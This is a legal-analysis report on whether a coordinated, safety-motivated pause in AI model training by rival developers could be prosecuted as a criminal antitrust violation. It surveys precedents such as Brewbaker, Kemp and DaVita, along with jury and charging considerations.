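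The change of administration made little difference to these prosecutions. When the jury convicted Lopez in April 2025, the Division's new head, Gail Slater, said the verdict sent a clear message that "the agreement is the crime." After the sentencing, she said courts would not resolve such conduct with a fine. Vedder Price's *DOJ Notches First Trial Win in Wage-Fixing Case* calls the verdict the first antitrust conviction by a jury since the Department announced its new policy in 2016. In early 2026 the Division still highlighted labor in its account of criminal investigations.

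So a string of losses does not necessarily stop the Division from prosecuting when its leaders care enough about the subject. They had political reasons to care about labor, since each case had identifiable workers who might have earned more, and officials of both parties wanted to be seen defending them. Slater spoke of nurses who deserved better, and Attorney General Pam Bondi called American workers the bedrock of the administration. Customers who had to wait a year for a better AI model would make weaker witnesses than underpaid nurses, particularly if the defense called scientists who thought the model might have been dangerous.

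The one trial victory also came in the labor case closest to ordinary price fixing. Lopez and others agreed to cap wages, and his fraud made him look dishonest. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Executive Sentenced to 40 Months in Prison for Wage Fixing* notes that the Division's no-poach prosecutions have still been largely unsuccessful. A publicly announced halt with no agreement on price would look more like the cases the Division lost, but secret terms on prices (form D) would make it look more like *Lopez*.

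Cautious prosecutors would also consider that the Division's labor campaign took eight and a half years from its 2016 warning to win a jury verdict. The Division could keep going after losses because there were always other employers to charge. But there are only a few frontier developers, and a pause among them might last a year or two, so the Division would probably get one attempt, against defendants who could pay for the best lawyers in the country.

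## Whether a criminal court would apply the per se rule to a joint halt

In *DaVita*, Judge Jackson ruled before trial that the per se rule could cover the charges. Developers charged over a joint halt would ask their judge to rule that it does not apply to them. If they succeeded, the case would probably end, because the Antitrust Division generally does not prosecute agreements that courts judge under the rule of reason. Courts have refused to apply the per se rule in two recent criminal cases. The decision in *Brewbaker* overturned a conviction, but the judge in *Kemp* later changed his mind and the defendants pleaded guilty.

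### The distributor that was meant to win

Contech made aluminum and steel pipe, and Pomona Pipe Products distributed it in North Carolina. The two also bid against each other for state contracts to install aluminum structures that prevent flooding. Writing for the Fourth Circuit in *United States v. Brent Brewbaker*, Richardson (2023) explained that each company made money whichever of them won. Contech's aluminum accounted for about 75% of Pomona's bid, and when Contech won, it paid Pomona to do the installation. The only other regular bidder usually bid higher than both.

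In 2009 Brent Brewbaker, a sales manager, took charge of Contech's bids. He or a subordinate began asking Pomona for its total price and adding a small percentage to it, so that Contech's bid would be higher. Brewbaker varied the percentage to avoid suspicion and deleted messages. Both companies certified that their bids were free of collusion. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which Prelogar, Kanter and colleagues later filed in the Supreme Court for the Justice Department, says that Pomona won about 340 contracts worth more than $23.9 million during the scheme. It also quotes Contech's antitrust training, which said that the company and its dealer could not agree on a bid price.

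The trial judge told the jurors that they "need not be concerned with whether the agreement was reasonable or unreasonable." The jury convicted Brewbaker of bid rigging and five counts of fraud, and he received 18 months in prison. Contech had already pleaded guilty.

Bid rigging appears on every list of crimes the Division prosecutes, yet in December 2023 the Fourth Circuit threw out the antitrust conviction. Richardson's reasoning depended on the difference between horizontal agreements between competitors and vertical agreements between companies at different levels of distribution, such as Nike and a shop that sells its shoes. Vertical limits on price have not been illegal per se since 2007, when the Supreme Court moved the last kind to the rule of reason. Contech and Pomona had both kinds of relationship. Richardson found that the Supreme Court had never said how to judge an agreement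 between such companies, so he treated it as a new category and presumed that the rule of reason applied.

Only economic evidence could overcome the presumption, and it would have to show that agreements of this type almost always harm competition and have no redeeming virtue. Kenneth Elzinga, an economist whose affidavit Contech had submitted, explained why such agreements might help competition. A manufacturer that also sells directly may undercut its own dealer, who may then stop promoting the product or drop it. If the manufacturer promises not to undercut the dealer, the dealer keeps selling, and the brand may compete better against other brands. For Richardson, it was enough that this could happen under arrangements of this type, and he did not find that it had happened in North Carolina.

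In the Department's petition, Prelogar and colleagues argued that the Fourth Circuit should have looked at what the agreement restrained, which was how two bidders competed, rather than at everything else the companies did together. Some of the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* had also bought gasoline from one another, and the Supreme Court still applied the per se rule. The petition also argued that because bid riggers often compensate the loser with a subcontract, the payoff itself could create the vertical relationship that protects them from prosecution under the Fourth Circuit's approach.

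That objection is persuasive, and others shared it. Wolters Kluwer's *You Are A Competitor If You Say So* called the decision a surprising departure from settled law. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in November 2024, so it remained in force in the states that the Fourth Circuit covers. Manatt's *Supreme Court Allows Anomalous Antitrust Carveout for Bid Rigging by Dual Distributors* describes this as an anomaly. Steiner and O'Rourke (2025), in *Cartels 2025*, expect the decision to make price-fixing and bid-rigging cases harder to bring wherever the companies also have a vertical relationship.

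Some AI developers do supply others; Google, for example, sells computing power to Anthropic. But the promise in *Brewbaker* could help the supplier sell more aluminum, whereas a developer that stops training needs less computing power. A halt would also include companies that buy nothing from each other. Prosecutors can usually bring a conspiracy case wherever any member acted to further it, so they would avoid the Fourth Circuit, which decided *Brewbaker*, if they could.

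Richardson's method would help the developers more than his holding would. He warned courts not to extend the per se rule by analogy or because prosecutors use a familiar label. Jackson had relied on an analogy, comparing DaVita's agreements with those of two film-booking agencies. A judge who followed Richardson and considered a safety halt a new type of agreement would want economic evidence about such halts, but there is almost none.

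His opinion also bears on the shared auditor in form B. Richardson explained that when competitors conspire through a company that deals with all of them, the per se rule applies to the agreement among the competitors, while the rule of reason applies to each competitor's separate contract with that company. Prosecutors would therefore need to prove that the developers had an understanding with one another, beyond their separate contracts with the auditor.

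### The heir hunters who divided their customers

Heir-location firms look for people who may inherit from someone who died without a will, and help them claim the money for a fee. One such firm, Kemp & Associates, sometimes contacted the same heir as a rival. According to the Department of Justice's *Heir Location Services Company and Co-Owner Plead Guilty To Antitrust Charge*, the two firms agreed that whichever reached an unsigned heir second would stop competing for that heir and for certain other heirs to the estate, in return for a share of the first firm's fees. The arrangement lasted from 1999 to 2014. The Department of Justice's *Per Se Rule Applies in Heir Location Prosecution* adds that the firms wrote the agreement down, monitored it and enforced it. Developers would have to do the same with a verified halt.

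A grand jury indicted Kemp and its co-owner, Daniel Mannix, in August 2016. Agreements to divide customers are normally illegal per se, but in June 2017 Judge David Sam decided to apply the rule of reason. A&O Shearman's *Reversing Prior Order, Utah District Court Holds Per Se Rule Applies* (2019) lists his reasons: the agreement covered only new customers, it affected few of them, and the industry was obscure and operated in an unusual way. Two months later he dismissed the indictment because he thought the government had filed it too late.

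The Department appealed both rulings. In 2018, the Tenth Circuit held that the indictment was timely and reinstated it. But the court could not review the choice of rule, because the statute on government appeals in criminal cases does not cover such an order. It also refused to intervene through mandamus, an exceptional order to a lower court. It therefore did not decide whether the per se rule applied, although it encouraged Judge Sam to reconsider.

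Hogan Lovells (2018) pointed out that prosecutors then had to either try the case under the rule of reason, against their own long-standing policy, or drop it. They instead asked Sam to reconsider, and he reversed his ruling in February 2019. He accepted the Tenth Circuit's view that the per se rule rests on experience with a type of business relationship, not with a particular industry. He also considered two exceptions, for a genuine joint venture and for an agreement without which a product could not exist, and found that neither applied.

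Kemp and Mannix pleaded guilty that July. The company agreed to a $1.53 million fine and Mannix to one of about $78,000. Prosecutors wanted him in prison, but he got probation, according to Law360's *USA v. Kemp & Associates et al*.

*Kemp* weakens the argument that courts have too little experience with AI to apply the per se rule to it, because judges also had little experience with heir hunting, the industry in that case. The developers would need to show that a promise to stop training differs in type from the agreements that courts already condemn regardless of industry.

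The case also shows how much power a trial judge has over an antitrust prosecution. Sam's first ruling stood for twenty months, and if he had not changed his mind, prosecutors could not have appealed it before trial. They can appeal a dismissal, so they would be better off if a doubtful judge dismissed the indictment, as Richardson said the judge in North Carolina should have done.

### Why the jury does not decide whether the agreement was reasonable

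Other appeals courts have firmly supported the per se rule in criminal cases. In *United States v. Aiyer* (2022), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, upheld the conviction of Akshay Aiyer, a former JPMorgan currency trader, for coordinating prices and bids with traders at rival banks. The court rejected his argument that the trial judge should have given more weight to his evidence that the coordination did not harm competition. Richardson cited that decision with approval and agreed that if an indictment describes an agreement in a settled category, such as price fixing between companies that are only competitors, a judge may not consider economic evidence about it. The developers' best hope is therefore to persuade a judge that a halt does not belong in a settled category.

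The defendants could also challenge the per se rule itself, though with little chance of success. A common argument is that the rule takes an element of the crime away from the jury. It relies on Supreme Court decisions, including *Gypsum*, that forbid judges to tell jurors to presume an element.

Courts treat the per se rule as part of the definition of the offense, not as a presumption about the facts. They have interpreted the Sherman Act to ban certain agreements outright, and the jury still decides whether the defendants made one. Similarly, a driver caught speeding at 90 miles an hour cannot ask a jury to find that speed reasonable.

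The Ninth Circuit gave this answer in 1972 in *United States v. Manufacturers' Association of the Relocatable Building Industry*, and followed that decision in 2021 when it upheld Lischewski's conviction in the tuna case. The Ninth Circuit's decisions bind federal trial judges in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. A judge there would almost certainly reject a general challenge to the per se rule.

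A narrower version of Lischewski's argument would suit AI developers better. If a judge first extended the per se rule to safety halts in their own case, they could not have known beforehand that it would apply. No earlier court would have considered whether such agreements are reasonable, and the jury would not be allowed to consider it either. Their complaint would be fairer than Lischewski's, because price fixing was already well known to be a crime.

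The Ninth Circuit's other decisions do not clearly favor either side. In *United States v. Brown* (1991), it upheld convictions over an agreement between billboard companies not to compete for sites that the other had leased. Because the companies needed the sites to produce the advertising space they sold, prosecutors could cite the case to argue that the per se rule also covers agreements about what goes into a product, such as training. But in *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021), a civil case, the court applied the rule of reason to one staffing agency's promise not to recruit another's employees, because the promise was ancillary to their joint work supplying nurses. Richardson also listed two Ninth Circuit decisions from the 1980s among those that used the rule of reason for companies with both horizontal and vertical relationships.

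### Whether a halt is an agreement to make less

The case for per se treatment relies heavily on *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) limited how many football games its member colleges could show on television, and two universities sued. In a passage that Felstead quotes, the Court wrote that price fixing and output limits between competitors are "ordinarily condemned as a matter of law" because they are so likely to harm competition. Felstead sees a coordinated pause as similar in form, since rivals would promise to stop developing and releasing products. He expects a court that accepted this description to find the pause illegal per se.

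However, the Court did not use the per se rule in *NCAA*, because college teams need rivals to play against. It still struck down the television limits under the rule of reason. The passage on output is therefore a statement of general law in a civil case that the Court decided on other grounds. Lower courts take such statements seriously, but this one would be a weak basis for sending someone to prison.

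John Bergmayer, legal director of the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies have made their position worse by how they describe a slowdown. In a report by the French technology site Clubic, he said that antitrust economists first look at whether an agreement reduces output, not at the reason the companies give. In his view, the companies should have emphasized joint work on safety protocols and presented slower releases as merely a result of that work. Holland & Knight similarly contrasts companies that promise to slow development together with companies that invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own schedule.

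Rewording the agreement would help the developers only if they also changed what they agreed to do. A signed limit on training would still be a limit whatever they called it, though a developer that truly sets its own schedule has not joined a halt. But prosecutors could quote executives who had called for slowing down together as evidence that the agreement's whole purpose was to reduce output.

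The developers could reply that the halt's purpose was safety, but that argument generally works only if the purpose involves a joint project or a benefit to competition. Holland & Knight quotes the Supreme Court's description of naked restraints as having "no purpose except stifling of competition." Read literally, that description would exclude any halt with a sincere safety motive, but courts do not read it so literally. The Supreme Court condemned a boycott by lawyers who refused court appointments, even though the boycott had a social aim.

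### Whether research counts as output

The developers' strongest argument against the per se label is that courts have little experience with agreements to stop research. Richardson quoted the Supreme Court's instruction that the per se rule applies only after courts have had "considerable experience with the type of restraint at issue." Most of the courts' experience with output limits concerns things companies could already sell, such as gasoline, lysine or football broadcasts. The smog case, over the pace of a technology, settled before trial. A company that starts a training run does not know how good the resulting model will be or whether it will be safe enough to release, so the effect of a halt on the number of products would be harder to predict than its effect on the number of training runs.

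Prosecutors would answer that training is closer to manufacturing than to research, because a training run produces the model that the company will sell, while a chemist who studies a new compound still has to work out how to produce it. An agreement not to train larger models would then resemble an agreement among carmakers not to build next year's cars. That argument is strong against a halt that covers finished commercial models, but weaker against one that covers only experiments several steps from a product, such as using AI to design its own successor.

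In the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, Congress also required courts to use the rule of reason for qualifying joint research ventures. But Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the act excludes agreements that restrict output. It also excludes most promises by a venture's members to stay out of other research. Felstead suggests amending the act to allow temporary output limits that demonstrably reduce risk and are subject to review. The need for an amendment is some evidence that the present law does not protect a halt.

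A judge would probably classify a signed promise not to train or sell any model above a certain size as an output restriction. That classification would be much more doubtful for an agreement to delay one type of model for a few months after it failed a test, because the agreement would resemble a product standard as much as a cut in supply.

### A halt attached to joint testing

According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, argued on LinkedIn that agreements to prevent catastrophic risks increase output and promote competition, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. By increasing output, he presumably means that a catastrophe would destroy far more production than a pause would. A court that applied the per se rule would not consider the argument about output, so the developers would first need to show that the halt was ancillary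 to something else.

According to the Department's *Brewbaker* petition, a judge should ask whether the restraint is ancillary to a legitimate collaboration and, if so, whether the whole arrangement helps competition under the rule of reason. The ancillary restraints doctrine goes back to an English case of 1711, in which a baker sold his business and promised not to compete with the buyer. The court enforced the promise because it made the business worth buying.

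A joint testing program could serve the same role as the bakery sale. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's released models. Felstead suggests they may have avoided unreleased ones for fear of regulators. Suppose two developers gave each other access to unreleased models for eight weeks and promised not to train successors until the tests were finished. Without the promise, either could use what it learned about its rival's model to get ahead during the tests. The promise would be short and would make the exchange safer for both, so a court could reasonably call it ancillary.

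A two-year halt would be difficult to justify in that way. Inspectors would still run tests, but mainly to check that everyone had stopped, so the testing would serve the halt. As Clubic explains, the ancillary argument is much weaker when the pause is the core of the agreement. Lawrence could respond that reducing the risk is itself the joint project and the halt is part of it. If courts accepted that, almost any restraint could count as ancillary to its own purpose, and the engineers could have saved their bidding ban by calling public safety a joint project.

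OpenAI's charter contains a harder example, a promise that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project." Felstead notes that a promise only to stop competing might be unilateral. Assistance would require the rival's consent, and he thinks the resulting agreement could count as an output restriction. But the agreement would also create a real collaboration, with people or computers moving to the rival's project. That would make it easier to defend under the ancillary restraints doctrine than a halt in which each company merely stops.

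Even a good ancillary argument might not prevent a trial. In *Brewbaker*, the indictment mentioned that Pomona was Contech's dealer, and that detail defeated the antitrust charge. Richardson remarked that prosecutors had not needed to include so many facts. Prosecutors in a later case could write a short indictment alleging only that rival developers agreed to stop producing new models. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss cannot consider facts outside the indictment, so the developers would have to prove their testing program at trial. The Department also maintains that defendants lose the ancillary defense if they do not request a jury instruction on it, and it said Brewbaker had lost the defense this way.

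### Agreements not to improve a product

If a court decided that a halt did not limit output, prosecutors could argue that it limited quality instead. According to Clubic, Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and a former deputy head of the Division, told reporters that a collective agreement not to deploy safety measures could lead to accusations of "quality manipulation". Clubic uses that term for competitors agreeing not to improve their products.

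Alford's example, as reported, is of companies jointly leaving out safety measures, which is nearly the opposite of a safety halt. It resembles what prosecutors said the carmakers had done with smog devices. But the general definition fits a halt well, because developers would be agreeing not to release better models. A halt could also delay safety improvements if the next generation of models would have been easier to control than the current one.

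The European Commission fined several carmakers a total of about $1 billion for a similar agreement. They had worked together on technology to clean exhaust and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The carmakers had not reduced the number of cars they sold, so the case shows that a competition authority can object to an agreement about quality alone. But the Commission cannot imprison anyone, and its decisions do not bind American courts. The Division's lists of crimes do not mention quality, and a prosecution over quality would be even more novel than one over output.

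### Why the dispute matters more in a criminal case

A civil case can usually continue even when it is unclear which rule applies. When Judge Kernodle refused to apply the per se rule to the alleged cut in coal output, the states continued their case under the rule of reason. A civil plaintiff can argue both rules from the start and let the judge choose after seeing the evidence.

Prosecutors have less freedom to switch theories. Richardson wrote that if an indictment alleges only a per se violation, the government cannot ask the jury to convict under the rule of reason, because that would change the charge the grand jury approved. If the per se theory failed, prosecutors would have to go back to a grand jury with a rule-of-reason charge. They would then need to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the halt did more harm than good to competition, and that the developers had known it probably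 would. Bringing that charge would also depart from the Department's usual charging policy.

That policy is not law, and the president could press the Department to make an exception. Clubic reports that after the September calls for a slowdown, Trump wrote on social media that the government had considerable criminal and regulatory power over the AI companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel. Neither statement concerned a particular agreement. They suggest that political officials might be quick to talk of crimes, but those officials could not lower the burden of proof.

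The developers could also argue that they lacked fair notice, a defense that carries little weight in a civil suit for an injunction. The Constitution requires fair warning of what the criminal law forbids, so a court may not punish people under an interpretation they could not have foreseen. Judges have unusual latitude in interpreting the Sherman Act, however. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that the Act was too vague to enforce criminally, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that people often have to judge matters of degree at their own risk. Jackson rejected the same kind of claim in *DaVita*.

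AI developers could still argue that they lacked fair notice more convincingly than DaVita did. No court has held that a safety halt to research is a crime, the Division's recent lists of crimes omit output restrictions, and Stanley Woodward has said that existing law leaves room for safety coordination. Prosecutors would point to the passage in *NCAA*, the lysine convictions and Amodei's statement that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging." They could also produce the articles and law firm bulletins that warned the companies during 2026. But those warnings mostly describe a risk, and Lawrence, who once ran the Division's policy work, thinks the law protects such agreements. Prosecutors would have trouble persuading a judge that the rule was clear to executives when the Division's former officials disagreed about it.

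A civil suit would avoid most of these difficulties. The Division could ask a court to end the halt, argue that it was illegal under both the per se rule and the rule of reason, and appeal if it lost. It could also obtain the first ruling on whether a safety halt is illegal per se. Developers who signed another one after that could no longer claim that they had no warning.

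## What the cases share, and how four forms of pause would fare

The Justice Department has usually sued in civil court, or left the suit to others, when companies said their agreement protected the public. The table compares those agreements with ones that led to criminal charges. The last row covers the closest criminal case so far to a prosecution over a joint halt. In 2026 the Department unsealed an indictment of four shipping container makers for agreeing to limit production.

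| Case | Restraint | Motive or defense | Openness | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gasoline, 1935–36 | Buying up surplus to raise prices | Ending price wars | Officials knew but had not approved it | Criminal | Companies and executives convicted |
| Doctors, late 1930s | Obstructing a prepaid health plan | Professional standards | Partly written into an ethics code | Criminal | Two societies convicted, all individuals acquitted |
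| Smog devices, 1955–69 | Common dates for new devices | Cleaner air | Cooperation public, dates secret | Criminal inquiry, then civil suit | Consent decree, no fine |
| Engineers, 1964–78 | No price quotes before selection | Safe structures | Public | Civil suit | Ban held illegal |
| Lysine, 1990s | Prices and sales volumes | No public purpose | Secret | Criminal | Companies and executives convicted |
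| Heir hunters, 1999–2014 | Dividing customers | No public purpose | Private | Criminal | Guilty pleas, no prison |
| Eggs, 2000s | Fewer hens per cage | Hen welfare | Public standards | Private civil suits | Producers won one trial and lost another |
| *Brewbaker*, from 2009 | Rigged bids | Supporting a dealer | Concealed | Criminal | Antitrust conviction reversed |
| Chicken, tried 2021–22 | Prices and bids | Denied any agreement | Private | Criminal | One company pleaded guilty, none of ten individuals convicted |
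| *DaVita*, 2012–19 | No recruiting of staff | Keeping and rewarding staff | Recruiters and applicants knew | Criminal | Acquitted |
| *Lopez*, tried 2025 | Cap on nurses' pay | No public purpose | Private | Criminal | Convicted, 40 months in prison with fraud |
| California emission limits, 2019 | Common limits on emissions | Climate | Public | Inquiry | Closed without a case |
| Coal, from 2021 | Alleged pressure to mine less | Climate | Public pledges | Civil suit by states | One settlement, the rest pending |
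| Shipping containers, 2019–24 | Limits on production, and prices | No public purpose | Secret | Criminal | Indictment unsealed in 2026 |

### What the convictions have in common

Most of the convictions involved agreements that moved money directly from customers or workers to the defendants. Drivers paid more for gasoline, farmers paid more for lysine, and nurses earned less. Prosecutors could explain the harm to a jury in a sentence. The defendants usually kept their agreements private, and the lysine producers worked hard to hide theirs.

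In the cases where the Department sued in civil court, closed its inquiry or lost at trial, usually the agreement was more open, it concerned something other than price, or prosecutors relied on a theory that no court had tested. All three would be true of a signed and published halt.

The pattern has exceptions. The medical societies said they were upholding professional standards, but a jury convicted two of them anyway, probably because they had attacked an outsider. The oil companies told officials about their buying program and were still convicted. The chicken executives were accused of secret price fixing, the most familiar antitrust crime, yet three trials produced no conviction. Prosecutors struggled to prove that the executives had an agreement, but proving one would be easy if AI developers had signed it.

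These cases cannot give a reliable rate of prosecution. This report includes them because they resemble a joint halt in some way, so they are not a representative sample of what the Division investigates. They also span ninety years of changing penalties and, like the Division's own counts, omit the agreements that prosecutors examined and decided not to pursue.

### The container makers' production limits

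The container indictment makes it harder to argue that prosecutors no longer consider output limits crimes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four of the World’s Largest Container Manufacturing Companies* (2026) describes a meeting in Shenzhen in November 2019, at which executives of four companies allegedly agreed to make fewer standard shipping containers. Two more companies joined by March 2020. By 2022 the group was capping its members' total container output, with a quota for each.

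The six companies made 95% of the world's standard containers, and the price more than doubled from 2019 to 2021, according to *Acting Assistant Attorney General Omeed A. Assefi Delivers Remarks on the Indictment*. One defendant's container profits rose from about $20 million to $1.75 billion.

The alleged agreement had much the same machinery as a verified pause:

| Container agreement, as alleged | Likely equivalent in a signed halt | What prosecutors would use it to show |
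|---|---|---|
| Fewer shifts and hours on each production line | A ceiling on the computing power for each training run | Each company gave up output it could have produced |
| 87 cameras on 49 production lines | Inspectors in data centers | Each company relied on the others to comply |
| No new factories | No new data centers for larger training runs | The limit covered future growth too |
| A fund with penalties for cheating | A payment by any company that breaks the limit | The promises were binding |

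As Felstead warned, the terms that make a pause work also help prove that the participants agreed to it. One of these terms is a trigger, such as a failed safety test, that obliges everyone to stop. If three companies halt on the day a trigger specifies, they cannot plausibly say that each decided for itself.

The two agreements differ in purpose. The indictment alleges that the container makers restricted output to raise prices, and the Department charged them with doing both. Assefi called it a price-fixing case and, on the day he announced it, still listed the Division's targets as people who "fix prices, rig bids, or allocate markets." So the indictment does not show that the Division would bring charges over a limit on output if it had no evidence about price. The indictment is also only an allegation, and when the Department announced it, the one executive under arrest was in France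 awaiting extradition.

### A draft charge against a signed halt

Suppose three American developers sign a two-year agreement, publish it, and explain in its opening paragraphs that their next models might escape human control. Each promises not to train a model with more computing power than a stated limit. A prosecutor could describe that agreement in a short indictment:

> From January 2027 until at least January 2028, in the Northern District of California and elsewhere, three companies that compete to develop and sell AI models agreed to limit the production of new models. Their chief executives negotiated and signed the agreement. Each company promised not to train any model with more than a set amount of computing power, admitted inspectors to verify this, and agreed to pay $1 billion if it broke the promise. The companies carried out the agreement, which affected sales throughout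 the United States. The agreement was an unreasonable restraint of trade and illegal per se under Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

The draft does not mention safety, because prosecutors would have learned from *Brewbaker* to leave out facts they do not need. The natural place to file is Northern California, where the Division's San Francisco office is already prosecuting the container case.

Prosecutors would also have to decide whether to allege that the developers meant to keep prices up. That allegation would make the case look like the container indictment and fit an established category. But prosecutors would have to prove it, and if the developers' messages were entirely about safety, the claim could make the rest of the case look dishonest. Without evidence on price, the draft above is probably the best they could do.

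### The signed halt from grand jury to verdict

Getting an indictment would be fairly easy. The government would show the grand jurors the signed agreement and call a witness to confirm that training had stopped. Defense lawyers cannot address a grand jury, so they would make their case beforehand to the Division's staff and senior officials. Their best argument would be that the companies will end the halt if the government objects to it. The two railway equipment makers with no-poach agreements avoided criminal charges by ending those agreements in time. A company that refused to end its halt after a warning could no longer make that argument.

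The developers would next ask the judge to dismiss the indictment. The government would rely on the older cases about limiting output and on Judge Jackson's ruling in *DaVita*. The defense would rely on Judge Richardson's opinion in *Brewbaker*, the courts' inexperience with agreements to stop research, and the lack of fair warning. A California judge would probably let the case go to trial, because the draft describes rivals agreeing to make less of what they sell.

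The judge might instead refuse to dismiss the case but rule that the jury must weigh the halt's harms and benefits. That could be worse for prosecutors than a dismissal because, as *Kemp* showed, they could not appeal that ruling before trial, and the indictment would not support a conviction under the rule of reason.

If the case stayed under the per se rule, much would depend on the jury instructions. Prosecutors would ask the judge to tell jurors that the developers are guilty if they knowingly agreed to limit training, even if they meant to protect the public. Most appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, support that view of intent. The defense would ask for a version of Jackson's instruction, which would require jurors to find that the agreement's purpose was to end meaningful competition between the developers. If the companies were testing one another's models during the halt,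 the defense could also ask for an instruction on ancillary restraints. The government has the better legal argument here, but a judge uneasy about the case could give the defense some of what it wanted, as Jackson did.

After the government presented its evidence, the defense would ask the judge to acquit without waiting for the jury. It would cite *Patel*, in which the judge acquitted the defendants because engineers had kept moving between the companies. The developers could show that they still competed on price, customer service, smaller models and new uses for existing ones. Prosecutors would answer that the engineers in *Patel* kept doing what the agreement supposedly prevented, while here nobody trained a model above the limit. That answer is convincing unless the agreement had wide exceptions. A cautious judge could let the jury decide first and rule on the motion afterward. If the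 judge then overturned a guilty verdict, the government could appeal.

In closing arguments, the prosecutor would say that the companies signed a promise to stop competing and then did so, and that the law leaves it to Congress to decide when competition is too dangerous. The defense would say that the government wanted to imprison people for being careful. All twelve jurors would have to agree to convict. Some of them would probably share the executives' fears about AI, and the prosecution would have no obvious victim to call as a witness. If the evidence showed only safety motives, an acquittal or a hung jury seems more likely than a conviction, but a few messages about how much money the halt would save could reverse that.

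The government's case is therefore weaker with the trial jury than with the grand jury or the judge, and prosecutors would know this before filing charges.

### Public pledges with no commitment

Under form A, developers announce separately when they would pause. A grand jury could still demand their messages and phone records. If prosecutors found only that each company had read the others' announcements, they would have evidence of parallel conduct and a shared concern about safety. The judge in the coal case thought similar evidence was barely enough to let a civil suit proceed.

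An indictment that merely alleged an agreement might survive a motion to dismiss, since the judge would have to accept the allegation as true. The judge would then probably grant a motion for acquittal, because no reasonable juror could find an agreement beyond a reasonable doubt from press releases. Arguments about the per se rule and the jury instructions would hardly matter.

The pledges would no longer be independent if one chief executive privately texted another, "We'll stop on Friday if you do," and the other said yes. The companies would then have an unwritten, secret version of form C. A jury might well judge them more harshly than if they had signed and published the agreement.

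### One auditor for every company

The most important term in form B requires a company to stop when a rival's model fails a test. Under this term, each developer agrees to give up output because of something that happened at another company. If the term were removed, each developer would only have hired an expert to say when its own model is unsafe, and prosecutors would have little to charge.

Even then, the government would need to show that the developers had agreed with one another. It could look for a clause that makes a contract take effect only when the other companies sign, or for meetings where rivals set the thresholds together. The developers would say that the auditor wrote the thresholds and offered everyone the same terms.

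At trial, the auditor would be a helpful witness for the defense because it could explain what a model did in testing and why a similar one might do the same. Jurors could then see a reason for each pause that had nothing to do with revenue. But the auditor could also hurt the defense by testifying that a developer had asked for a threshold that would stop a particular competitor. The developers would be safer if the auditor could recommend, but not require, that other companies stop.

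### A halt with hidden terms

Under form D, prosecutors could leave the safety agreement out of the charge or treat it as cover. The lysine producers used a similar trick, a fake agenda that listed the environment among its topics, and a jury would recognize it. If the hidden terms fixed prices or divided customers, the per se rule would clearly apply, the developers could not claim a lack of warning, and evidence about safety would be mostly irrelevant. Prosecutors might have trouble proving a hidden agreement, as they did in the chicken trials. But a developer whose lawyers found the secret terms would have a strong reason to seek leniency before its rivals did.

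Some hidden terms would be more damaging than others. A secret minimum price would turn the case into ordinary price fixing, while a secret release date would be closer to the smog agreement, over which the Department chose a civil suit. The secret date would still hurt the developers badly, because they would have to explain why they published the training limit but concealed the date.

### What would put an executive in danger

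Under form C, the chief executives' signatures would prove the personal participation that prosecutors have to show. A safety director who negotiated the training limit with rivals would also be at risk of prosecution, while an engineer who shut down a training run on instructions would be very unlikely to be charged.

Under form B, the question would be what each executive knew about the other contracts. A chief executive who dealt only with the auditor could say so, but one who called rivals to ask whether they had signed would have created some of the missing evidence of an agreement among the companies.

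Public statements are weaker evidence than signatures. The subscribers' class action relies largely on what the companies' leaders said on September 12, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all responded favorably to Amodei's essay that day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* adds that the complaint traces the coordination to July, when the leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. Civil suits like this one are more likely than a case brought by the Division.

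Prosecutors could use those statements as evidence of motive. They could also quote Altman, who wrote that OpenAI did not think it needed "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin, and present this to a jury as a decision to go ahead without permission. In context, though, Altman was writing about giving the public confidence in safety, which a company can do without limiting what it trains.

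None of this proves that anyone promised a rival to stop. Four executives can favor the same policy without agreeing to carry it out together. Under the rules of evidence, prosecutors could use an executive's own post against that executive. To use it against the others as a conspirator's statement, they would first have to persuade the judge that a conspiracy existed and that the post was meant to further it.

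Juries have sometimes acquitted individuals even when they thought an agreement existed or could have found one, as in the doctors' case and *DaVita*. Jurors do not give reasons for their verdicts, but they may think prison is too harsh for someone who did not hide the conduct or get rich from it. They may also blame an institution for a decision that several people made.

People who went to prison for antitrust crimes were less sympathetic defendants than an AI executive who signed a public halt and lost money on it would be. The lysine executives met secretly to raise prices, and Lopez deceived the buyer of his company. An AI executive who privately told investors that a halt would rescue the company's profits would look more like the people juries convict.

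The government would at least be able to bring the AI executives to court. *DOJ Says Container Makers Fixed Prices During Pandemic* (Koenig 2026) notes that most of the container defendants may be beyond the reach of American courts, and charges against fugitives can get attention for years without a jury ever hearing them. Chief executives who live and work in California would have to stand trial or plead guilty, but at trial prosecutors would have to prove their case against defendants with very good lawyers.

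### Reasons for the Division to hold back

When the Department announced the container charges, Stanley Woodward, who has been running the Division, accused the previous administration of "weaponization of the Department through novel criminal prosecution theories." He was attacking political opponents and did not name the cases he meant. Defense lawyers would still quote the remark to the Division, since treating a safety halt as a crime would be an especially novel theory.

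Openness would also count in the developers' favor. The container executives allegedly wrote to one another about deleting emails, and one warned that customers might accuse them of price manipulation. Prosecutors like such evidence because it shows that defendants knew they were doing wrong. Developers who asked the Division for a meeting, published their agreement and invited inspectors would have left a record suggesting that they saw nothing wrong in what they were doing.

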